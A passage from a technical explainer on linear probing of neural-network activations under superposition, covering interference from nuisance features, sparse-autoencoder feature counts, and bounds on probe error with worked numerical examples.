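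A feature with a capacity below 1 can still have an exact probe. The cat and happiness directions from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), overlap by 0.6, so each feature has a capacity of 1/1.36, or about 0.74, yet both have exact probes. In an appendix, Scherlis and colleagues give an alternative definition of capacity. They rescale the space until the stored directions spread evenly over it, then take the squared length of the feature's new direction. Both capacities are 1 under this definition. In general, this second measure is 1 exactly when the feature has an exact probe, whereas C_i is 1 only when the feature's direction is orthogonal to all the others.

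### Nuisance features that do not vary freely

The proof relies on comparing inputs that differ in only one nuisance feature. If such inputs never occur, b·a_j can be nonzero for some j, and an exact probe may exist even though a_c lies in the nuisance span.

Mutual exclusion can allow this but does not guarantee it. For example, an antipodal pair represents two features on one line as h = f_1 − f_2, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the two are never active together. Then h is 1, 0 or −1, and the corresponding values of the first feature are 1, 0 and 0. No linear probe gives all three values, even with a constant term, because the points (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, 0) do not lie on a straight line. A linear classifier can still detect the first feature, because h is above one half exactly when that feature is active. So perfect classification accuracy does not show that a probe recovers a feature's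 value.

If exactly one of the two features is always active, h is always 1 or −1, and (h + 1)/2 gives the first feature exactly. The same approach works for the three directions at 120 degrees. When exactly one of the features is active, with value 1, the expression (2/3)(a_1·h) + 1/3 equals 1 for the first feature and 0 for the other two. The features then satisfy the linear equation f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 1, which reduces the number of dimensions needed by one, but no more. With five such features at the corners of a pentagon, an exact probe for one corner would have to equal zero at the other four, which is impossible because those four do not lie on a line.

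Other linear constraints have the same effect. Suppose that a layer records the number of words of praise in a review, the number of words of complaint, and the total of the two. These three features fit into a plane if each direction has squared length 2/3, praise and complaint overlap by −1/3, and the total overlaps each of them by 1/3. For a review with four words of praise and two of complaint, the total is six, and reading along the praise direction gives

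(2/3) × 4 − (1/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 6 = 4.

The praise feature contributes only 2.67 of this, and the other 1.33 comes from interference. Prieto and colleagues show more generally that if the features vary within at most d dimensions of the m-dimensional space of feature values, a suitable choice of directions makes linear reading exact. Interference on feature i is then a fixed fraction of f_i itself. The representation directions can overlap and span the whole space without causing error.

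In the review example the constraint holds by definition, so one could equally say that the layer stores two features rather than three. Most regularities in text are only statistical, though, and Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer lines up with the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in the data that shaped the read-out.

Narrow datasets are the most common case in practice. Suppose only 50 nuisance features vary across a collection of templated sentences, while everything else stays fixed. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the 50 nuisance directions span at most 50 dimensions, and a_c will usually lie outside that span. The fixed features add the same vector to every activation, and the probe's constant offsets its effect. An exact probe then exists for these sentences, even if the layer stores millions of features.

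A probe that is exact on one dataset may not be exact on any other. In the earlier example, with sentiment along (1, 0), sport along (0.6, 0.8) and past tense along (0, 1), every sentiment probe had interference from sport, past tense or both. But if every text in the dataset is in the past tense, so that the past-tense feature always has value 1, the probe (1, −0.75) with a constant of 0.75 reads sentiment exactly, whether or not the text is about sport. On present-tense texts, the same probe always reads 0.75 too high, and measuring its accuracy on the original dataset would not reveal this error.

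Even in a narrow dataset, a concept may have no exact probe. If the only nuisance feature that varies points in the opposite direction to the concept, the concept's direction still lies in the nuisance span. With few texts, it is also easy to conclude wrongly that an exact probe exists. If there are no more than d + 1 texts and their activations are in general position, then for any set of labels, even random ones, some linear probe fits exactly.

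Elhage and colleagues found that each feature in a toy model can also get nearly its own axis when the dataset is narrow. They trained a model with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set became active together. The model stored all 20 features in its 10 dimensions, but the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. A researcher who used only inputs from one set would see hardly any superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that something similar might happen in real networks on parts of their data.

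A recent theorem appears to contradict the counting argument. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass much of their information through linear maps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that any feature decoded by such a map must occupy a subspace that stays the same in every context. Their proof uses the fact that the decoded value is w·h for some fixed vector w, so if two contexts give the same value, their vectors h can differ only at right angles to w.

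The theorem assumes that the linear map recovers the feature in all contexts, but according to the counting argument, it does not do so for a concept inside the nuisance span. Saurez and colleagues then write h as a multiple of the feature's direction plus a remainder at right angles to it. Any vector can be split this way along any direction, and nuisance features can still contribute to the multiple.

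Their experiments support the weaker claim that linear output stages encourage representations that linear probes can read. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the network developed a circular arrangement of numbers, and the linear probe succeeded in those cases. The experiments do not show that such readings are free of interference.

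### Changing the inner product

A suitable choice of inner product might make a concept orthogonal to its nuisances after all. In theory, the causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch, mentioned earlier, does this for causally separable concepts, whose values can occur in every combination. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) sets out, it amounts to whitening the vectors that a language model's last layer uses to score possible next words, by their covariance matrix Σ, and then taking the ordinary inner product. For two directions x and y, this gives

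⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y.

According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, the same inner product also converts a concept's direction in the space of word vectors into the direction that changes the concept when added to the activations.

At most d nonzero directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal under any inner product, because every inner product is the ordinary one after some invertible linear change of coordinates. For example, a linear map can make the cat and happiness directions orthogonal by sending them to (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the same map sends a third direction, originally (0, 1), to (−0.75, 1.25), which overlaps with both. If a layer represents more than d concepts and every pair of them is causally separable, some pairs cannot be exactly orthogonal.

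Changing the inner product also cannot move a concept out of the nuisance span. If a_c were a weighted sum of the a_j and orthogonal to each of them, its inner product with itself would be zero, but a nonzero vector's inner product with itself is always positive.

Measurements showing that concept directions are nearly orthogonal fit superposition as well as they fit separate subspaces, because superposition also relies on nearly orthogonal directions. *When Language Representations Interact* treats near-zero causal inner products as a sign of approximate separability, and structured departures from zero as residual association between concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts are often nearly orthogonal even under the ordinary inner product in models such as LLaMA-2, although the theoretical conditions for this can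 fail in practice.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Under the premises so far, each concept has a single direction, but concepts such as the days of the week need more than one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature for location might split into latitude and longitude, which vary independently, and a feature for dog breeds might split into one direction per breed, which never occur together.

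To look for irreducible features, they used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and examined what each group represented. In GPT-2 they found days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century arranged in circles, and in Mistral 7B they found the same for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

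Engels and colleagues restate superposition for features that each have their own low-dimensional subspace. There are many more features than dimensions, and any two subspaces are nearly orthogonal, meaning that a unit vector from one has an inner product of at most δ with a unit vector from the other. The same counting argument applies to planes and larger subspaces. For example, at most d/2 planes can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. A linear map that cancels every nuisance feature also cancels any part of the concept's subspace that lies in the span of the nuisance features, so if they span the whole space, the map cancels the concept entirely.

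Curved concepts lead to the same place. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats the activation vector as the sum of a concept part and a nuisance part. As the concept's value z changes, the concept part traces a curve or a surface, which may bend through many dimensions. Modell shows that it can always be written as

u_1 g_1(z) + u_2 g_2(z) + …,

where the u's are fixed directions and the g's are functions of the concept's value. A curved concept is therefore a concept with several directions whose values depend on one another. The smallest subspace that contains the curve serves as its block. Modell assumes that the concept and the nuisances are statistically independent, but his definition does not prevent their subspaces from overlapping.

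His method first searches for the functions of the concept that a linear probe can predict best, then estimates a direction for each. He applied it to the activations of Llama 2-7b for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and for 17,381 places in the United States. The functions approximately separated the decades and many of the states. Adding vectors that followed the time curve influenced the release years the model gave, so the model uses the curve. Some functions were much easier to predict than others, and accuracy on new data eventually fell to zero as the method added more functions. A linear probe may therefore be able to read only some functions of a curved concept, and some of those more accurately than others.

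Bending increases the number of dimensions a separate block needs. Modell interprets 32 functions for location, although a map has only two dimensions. A block for all 32 would take up 32 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2-7b, which can fit at most 128 mutually orthogonal blocks of that size.

Allowing a concept to have several dimensions can also lower the count. Seven separate features for the days of the week would add seven to m, but if the model arranges the days in a circle, they take up only two dimensions. For such concepts, the comparison with d has to use the sum of the individual features' dimensions, not the number of labels a researcher can give them.

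## Evidence that trained networks store more features than dimensions

The counting argument applies to a concept only if its direction is a weighted sum of the nuisance directions. This is easy to check in a toy model, where the experimenter supplies the features and can inspect the weights. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the evidence for real networks is indirect. It bears on three separate claims:

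- **Overlap:** the directions of different features are not orthogonal.
- **Count:** the layer stores more than d features, and some read-out can recover them.
- **Use:** later layers act on those features.

As the cat and happiness directions showed, a concept's direction can overlap nuisance directions without lying in their span. But if there are more than d features, each one's direction lies in the span of the others unless the directions have a special arrangement. The argument doesn't require the network to use the nuisance features, because a nuisance feature that moves the activations disturbs a probe whether or not a later layer responds to it.

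### Overlapping directions

Some evidence for overlap in language models comes from neurons that respond to unrelated things. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on the Pythia family of language models to detect more than a hundred yes-or-no properties of text, allowing each probe only a few neurons. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of its parts. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition but did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. In middle layers, they also found single neurons that detected a whole context, such as French text.

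Mixed neurons can arise without superposition. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with more than enough dimensions for their features. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity then kept them there. Judging neurons by the texts that activate them most is also unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the texts that most activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those that most activated trained neurons. Mixed neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network stores more than d features, and even weaker evidence that a given concept lies in the nuisance span.

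A language model's output layer gives a firmer count. To score possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), the model takes the inner product of its final activation vector with one vector per token. The model uses tens of thousands of these token vectors in a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal and some must overlap. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that such overlap helps explain why wider models have lower loss. In d dimensions, the mean squared overlap of evenly spread directions is about 1/d, and the loss in their toy model fell at the same rate as d increased. Across open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the fall in loss, close to the predicted 1.

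Shi and colleagues point out that that analysis treats tokens as features and does not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers usually place probes. Token vectors are also probe directions, not representation directions. The counting argument requires nuisance features to vary independently, but the scores cannot all do so because each is a linear function of the same d numbers.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked for signs of overlap in the connections between features. Suppose one layer writes feature j along a_j and the next reads feature i along b_i. The effective weight from j to i is b_i·a_j, the same factor that multiplies f_j in a probe's interference. If the directions overlap, this weight can be nonzero even when a connection between the two features isn't useful. Olah and colleagues call these by-products interference weights.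 They don't reduce the network's loss and may increase it.

To demonstrate interference weights, Olah and colleagues trained the ReLU toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active on 2% of inputs, and stopped training before it fully converged. They separated useful weights from interference by deleting each weight and measuring the change in loss. They then trained a second model from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

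Both the spread of the weights and the comparison between two models resembled results that Anthropic published in 2023 for the weights connecting autoencoder features to output tokens in a one-layer language model. The match was imperfect because, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text, the apparently useful weights and the apparent interference overlapped in size. A second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, reproduced that overlap.

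Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. Inaccurately estimated features could also produce weights that differ between two models, and Shi and colleagues note that autoencoder features can vary between fits. If the interpretation is right, the network's own read-outs pick up interference, though a better probe direction might still avoid it, as in the cat example.

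Overlap might also serve a purpose, though it would still interfere with probes. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that non-orthogonal directions encode how features combine, so that a neuron responding to both "late" and "party" may be computing something like "fashionable". Adding a component for such combinations to a 50,000-unit autoencoder for OpenLLaMA-3B reduced reconstruction error by 23%, but linear terms provided 95.5% of that improvement. Claflin also suggests that much larger autoencoders might learn some of these combinations without the added component.

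### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

The best-known evidence that networks store more than d features comes from sparse autoencoders. Each unit of an autoencoder, called a latent, has two directions. The encoder direction works like a probe, in that its inner product with h determines how active the latent is, with small values counted as zero. The decoder direction is the vector that an active latent adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction of h, so researchers treat it as an estimate of a representation direction.

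In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions. They picked 200 latents at random and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. For one standard autoencoder design, the average accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If every latent with a good description were a feature, the layer would store about 30 times as many features as it has dimensions.

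But researchers choose the number of latents in every dictionary (the full set of latents), and here they chose 73,728. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were ever active. According to the release notes for Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, many latents probably overlap, and 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

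Autoencoders can also split one feature among many latents. In a 2024 case study by Braun and colleagues, an autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction, although replacing the activations' values along that direction barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used only two latents around that direction.

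To test whether autoencoders need the right directions to score well, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some directions fixed at random values or kept close to them. The table shows averages over three runs at the same layer. The probing test predicts a property of the text from a single latent, and a score of 0.5 is chance. The editing test changes latents so that, for example, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

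| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions held within cosine 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with nearly random decoder directions also scored 0.88 on the description test, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10^−315 that a given feature direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions. So these decoder directions are almost certainly not the network's feature directions, even though the latents seem meaningful and edits to them work.

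The description and probing tests measure when each latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in that version it was trained freely. The result therefore casts more doubt on using decoder directions to estimate representation directions than on the claim that many properties are readable.

The version with random encoder directions also challenges that claim. Training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the decoder, yet about 30% of the sampled latents scored above 0.7 on the description test. At that rate, random directions would produce about 22,000 latents with fairly accurate descriptions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Finding more describable latents than dimensions therefore doesn't show that a network stores that many features. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders found features in transformers with random weights.

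Fully trained autoencoders still scored significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on autoencoders.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the fourth design recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, mostly the most common features. The number of features an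 autoencoder finds can therefore be too high because it splits features, or too low because it misses rare ones.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a count that depends on how activity is spread over the latents. If p_i is latent i's share of the total activation across a sample, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

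Four equally active latents give F = 4, while four that account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the total activity give about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the network would need to avoid interference, so they take F/d above 1 as a sign of superposition.

In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known degree of superposition. It was at most 1 for compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, so not every trained network appears to be in superposition. This was probably because the inputs to those networks were not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the measure peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined.

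The formula uses only how active each latent is, not its direction. Splitting one feature into ten equally active latents would increase F, and F would not include a feature that the autoencoder misses. Bereska and colleagues found that, with suitable regularisation, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. That makes the count less dependent on the researcher's choice of dictionary size, but F could still level off at the wrong number.

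Even a large dictionary provides no direct test of whether a concept lies in the nuisance span. The concept's direction would nearly always be a weighted sum of the other latents' decoder directions. The same would be true with a dictionary of 73,728 random directions, because any 2,304 of them span Gemma-2-2B's activation space. Checking for such a sum would be informative only if the decoder directions were known to match the network's features, and the random-direction results give little reason to assume this.

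### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe's success does not show that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Hänni and colleagues about random one-layer networks with sparse yes-or-no inputs. For any two inputs, a linear read-out can estimate whether both are active, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. These networks are untrained, so they did not learn the combinations for any purpose. A probe that finds a similar combination in a trained model may also have found a by-product that the model does not use.

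Small networks can learn to compute with more features than neurons, although an early demonstration turned out to be misleading. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that features were sharing neurons. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up had also mixed other features into the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

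Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixing. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread the errors almost evenly over all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity pattern to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

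This is good evidence that a network can both store more features than it has dimensions and use them, but it comes from only one small network on an artificial task. The difference between the two losses also makes it risky to assume that language models, which are trained with a third loss, do the same.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that cause large errors, are another possible sign that feature directions overlap. If they do, many small disturbances can add up along one read-out direction. In synthetic experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, attacks stopped working when the network had as many dimensions as features. But if overlap were the main cause of such errors in general, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that this training sometimes increased the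 number of effective features instead.

In language models, overlap between concept vectors predicts some errors on ordinary questions. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions whose steps the model could answer separately. For each step, they took the activation vector at the end of the one-step question and subtracted the average for similar prompts. They measured overlap as the absolute cosine between the two resulting vectors. When they grouped the two-step questions by overlap, groups with more overlap had lower accuracy (r = −0.855).

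The same pattern appeared for facts in other languages. In each language, the model made more errors on facts when the activation vector for the English question overlapped more with a subspace estimated from 8,000 texts in that language.

A correlation between group averages can be much stronger than the correlation for individual questions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". For individual questions, the models' correlations between overlap and correctness ranged from −0.28 to 0.05 and were mostly negative. In the strongest case, overlap accounted for only about 8% of the variation in whether the model was right.

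The SCAN models also show that features can overlap even when dimensions aren't scarce. A 64-dimensional model has more than enough dimensions to give each of SCAN's few command words its own orthogonal direction. Yet when the training data covered only 8% of the possible commands, the words clustered by role, with actions in one group and operators such as "twice" in another. With 80% coverage, the words' directions were closer to orthogonal.

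Each vector in the Llama experiments is an activation at the end of a question, so it carries information about the whole question rather than giving the direction of a single feature. The two steps in the example both involve George Orwell, so a high cosine may reflect content that the questions share rather than overlap between distinct features. Lu and colleagues did not alter the overlap in Llama to see whether the errors changed. Their results link the geometry of concept vectors to behaviour, but do not show whether any concept's direction lies in the span of its nuisances.

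## How much error interference leaves in a single probe

A concept whose direction lies in the nuisance span has no exact probe, but its best probe may still make only small errors. Estimating them requires one addition to the additive model: a vector ξ for whatever the listed features leave out. Besides the signal and the interference, the reading of a probe b for concept c then has a third part, the noise b·ξ:

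b·h = f_c (b·a_c) + the sum over nuisance features j of f_j (b·a_j) + b·ξ.

The distinction between interference and noise depends on which features have been identified. An unidentified feature counts as noise, but it disturbs the reading in the same way as a known one. Garg and colleagues call interference positive if it inflates the reading and negative if it deflates it. When many nuisance features are active, the two kinds partly cancel.

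The probe's constant removes the average interference, so only the variation around that average causes error. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with one another and with the noise, and let σ_j² be the variance of feature j. The mean squared error is then

(1 − b·a_c)² σ_c² + the sum over j of (b·a_j)² σ_j² + the variance of b·ξ.

If b·a_c = 1, the reading is on the right scale and the term with σ_c² is zero. Shortening b reduces the interference and noise but makes the reading of the concept too small. Residual error is the error that the best probe of a given type still makes with unlimited data of this uncorrelated kind. Correlations in the training data can add to it.

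### Tilting the probe away from strong nuisances

Suppose the only nuisance feature has variance σ_n², and its direction has cosine ρ with the concept's direction, a_c. Both directions have length 1, and the noise has variance τ² in every direction. A probe along a_c picks up interference with variance ρ²σ_n² and noise with variance τ². The exact probe described earlier removes the interference, but its squared length is 1/(1 − ρ²), so it multiplies the noise variance by that factor. For the cat probe (1, −0.75), ρ is 0.6 and the factor is 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

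Removing the interference therefore lowers the total error variance only if σ_n² is larger than τ²/(1 − ρ²). The best linear probe tilts part of the way toward the one that removes all the interference, and it tilts further when the nuisance is stronger. The table shows this for the cat example with a noise variance of 1. Each probe has b·a_c = 1, so the error variances are comparable.

| Variance of the nuisance | Error along a_c | Error with exact cancellation | Error of the best probe | Best probe |
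|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 1.03 | (1, −0.05) |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.22 | (1, −0.29) |
| 10 | 4.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 | (1, −0.65) |

A least-squares fit would also shorten each of these best probes, without changing its direction.

Radio engineers face the same trade-off when several users transmit at once and a receiver has to recover one user's signal. Their "matched filter" corresponds to the probe along a_c, and their "decorrelator" to the probe that cancels every nuisance. *Asymptotic distributions of the signal-to-interference ratios of LMMSE detection in multiuser communications* (2007) studies a third receiver, the linear one with the smallest mean squared error. *Central limit theorem for signal-to-interference ratio of reduced rank linear receiver* (2008) gives its formula, which in the present notation is

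b = N⁻¹ a_c, up to a scale factor.

N is the covariance matrix of the interference plus noise, so it measures how much the activations vary in each direction for reasons other than the concept. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions where this variation is large. The resulting probe also has the highest possible ratio of signal variance to interference-plus-noise variance.

### A budget for all the probes together

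Tilting can help one concept a great deal, but there is a limit to how well linear probes can do on all the features at once. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and always guessing the feature's average gives 0. If the features are uncorrelated, the R² values of their best linear probes satisfy

R_1² + R_2² + … + R_m² ≤ d,

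so the average R² is at most d/m.

To prove this, shift and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. Covariance then behaves like an inner product, and the m uncorrelated features behave like perpendicular unit vectors. The possible readings b·h form a space of at most d dimensions, because b has d coordinates. The best linear probe's R² for a feature is the squared length of that feature's projection onto this space. Choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, so that each feature's R² is the sum of its squared inner products with them. Each of these vectors adds at most 1 to the total R² across all m features, and there are at most d of them, so the total is at most d. Without noise, the total equals d if the representation directions span the activation space.

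The capacities described earlier obey the same limit, and the two results are connected. Scherlis and colleagues show that C_i is the squared correlation between feature i and the reading along its own direction, if the features are uncorrelated with equal variances and there is no noise. For the cat and happiness features, reading along a_i gives an R² of 0.74 each, a total of 1.47 out of a possible 2. The best linear probes recover both features exactly, for a total of 2.

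Scherlis and colleagues also suggest that their alternative definition of capacity corresponds to the optimal linear read-out, though they say they have not checked the mathematics. A short calculation confirms it. Their rescaling spreads the representation directions evenly, so the coordinates of the activation vector are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The best probe's R² for feature i is then the sum of the feature's squared correlations with the coordinates, which equals the squared length of the feature's rescaled direction.

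If every feature has the same variance σ², the budget for R² turns into a lower bound on the error. The mean squared errors of all m probes add up to at least

σ²(m − d).

Shi and colleagues derive the same bound from the matrix of inner products b_i·a_j. Perfect reading would require this matrix to be the identity, which has rank m, but the matrix of inner products has rank at most d.

A related bound applies to the representation directions alone. If they all have length 1, their squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, come to at least

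m(m − d)/d.

The m × m matrix of inner products has 1s on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. This sum is at least m²/d, which it reaches when d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of m gives the bound on the off-diagonal entries.

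The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, attains both bounds. Its squared overlaps add up to 7.5, so the total error is 7.5σ² if each probe is simply a_i, compared with a minimum of 3σ² for the best linear probes. Shi and colleagues show that the ratio between the two errors is m/d whenever the directions spread evenly, which is 2.5 here. The best probes also point along the a_i and differ only in being 0.4 times as long. At full length, a probe's error is 1.5σ², which is worse than the σ² from always guessing the feature's average. At the shorter length, it is 0.6σ².

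These bounds apply to averages and totals, so the R² for a particular concept can be much higher than the average. In the earlier example of five features in three dimensions, the feature with its own axis has an R² of 1, and the other four have 0.5 each. But the bound on the total limits how many features can have a high R². In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,551 uncorrelated features can have an R² of 0.9 or more, however many the layer stores.

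Correlated features can exceed the budget. For example, counts of praise words, complaint words and the two combined fit in two dimensions, because the third count is the sum of the first two. Linear probes read all three exactly, so their R² values add up to 3. The bounds also don't apply to nonlinear read-outs, and Shi and colleagues add that the bounds don't directly limit the network's loss on its own task. The bounds concern the error in estimating a feature's value, which can be large even when a probe is very good at detecting whether the feature is present.

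### One hundred thousand features in 4,096 dimensions

A worked example illustrates the difference between estimating and detecting. Its figures are an original calculation for an idealised layer, not measurements of a trained model. The layer has 4,096 dimensions and stores 100,000 features along random unit vectors. Each feature is independently active, with value 1, on one input in a thousand, so on average 100 are active at once. The only noise is interference from other active features. The probe for the concept is the concept's own unit vector, a_c.

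Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses interference between random directions of this kind. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special. Overlaps with different nuisances are equally likely to be positive or negative, so their variances add. The variance of the interference is therefore roughly the number of active nuisances divided by d. Here it is

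99,999 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 4,096 = 0.0244,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.156.

The concept's variance is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, so the variance of the interference is about 24 times that of the signal. This gives an R² of 0.039. Changing the probe's direction hardly helps, because other features interfere from every direction. Across all the features, the best linear probes have an average R² of 4,096/100,000, or 0.041. Arranging the feature directions better wouldn't help much either, since their average squared overlap is only about 4% above the minimum that the bound allows.

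The probe can still detect whether an input contains the concept, even though it is almost useless by this measure. Its readings are centred on 1 for inputs with the concept and on 0 for inputs without it. A threshold at 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from either centre. If the interference follows a normal distribution, the probe misses about 0.07% of inputs with the concept and wrongly flags the same share of inputs without it.

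But inputs without the concept are 999 times as common as inputs with it. In a million inputs, about 1,000 contain the concept. The probe flags 999 of them, but it also flags about 680 inputs that don't contain the concept. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that contain the concept, is therefore about 59%.

The next table adds two measures and repeats the calculation with every feature, including the concept, active four times as often. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen input without it.

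| | 100 features active on average | 400 features active on average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of interference | 0.156 | 0.312 |
| R² | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| AUC | above 0.9999 | 0.988 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 99.93% | 94.6% |
| Accuracy of always answering "absent" | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Inputs with the concept that the probe misses | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Precision | 59% | 6.5% |

With 100 active features, the probe ranks inputs almost perfectly but is barely more accurate than always answering "absent". With 400, it still ranks them well, but it is less accurate than always answering "absent", and about 14 of every 15 flags are false alarms. R² stays the same despite this deterioration, because the variances of the concept and the interference both grow about fourfold, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

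The error also depends on the threshold. With 100 active features, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67 increases precision to about 99%, while the share of missed inputs rises only to about 1.7%. With 400 active features, no threshold works as well. Raising it to 1 gives a precision of about 75% but misses half of the inputs with the concept.

Researchers often test probes on balanced data, in which half the texts contain the concept. Balancing the data raises the concept's variance from 0.001 to 0.25. If the nuisances stay as they are in the 100-feature case, the same direction then has an R² of 0.91 and a precision of 99.9% at a threshold of 0.5. Neither figure measures how many false alarms the probe would raise on ordinary text, where the concept is rare. Scores from balanced and unbalanced tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same probe and network.

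These percentages depend on the far tail of the interference distribution, where a normal approximation may be inaccurate. Vompa compared a normal approximation with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with between 2 and 24 features active and 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. However, Vompa fixed the number of active features within each setting, while here it varies from input to input. If the number varies around an average of 100, the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 rises to nearly 0.08% and the precision falls to about 57%.

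Other noise has a larger effect. Vompa points out that the variances of independent interference and noise add, so a probe can tolerate less noise when interference is heavy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction to the 100-feature case raises the total standard deviation from 0.156 to 0.185. The AUC stays above 0.999, but the precision at a threshold of 0.5 falls to about 22%.

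Real features do not have random directions or occur independently, so interference with a particular concept may be much greater or much smaller than calculated here. The calculation also concerns one probe's average performance. Reading every feature accurately on every sparse input, which Garg and colleagues study, requires more dimensions.

### How much nuisance a larger subspace lets in

For a concept with several directions, a researcher may keep an r-dimensional subspace instead of a single reading. The average squared overlap of 1/d then gives the amount of nuisance that enters. Choose r perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's subspace. The squared length of a nuisance direction's projection onto the subspace is the sum of its squared inner products with these vectors, and each averages 1/d if the nuisance direction is random. On average, the subspace therefore receives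 a share

r/d

of the nuisance direction's squared length.

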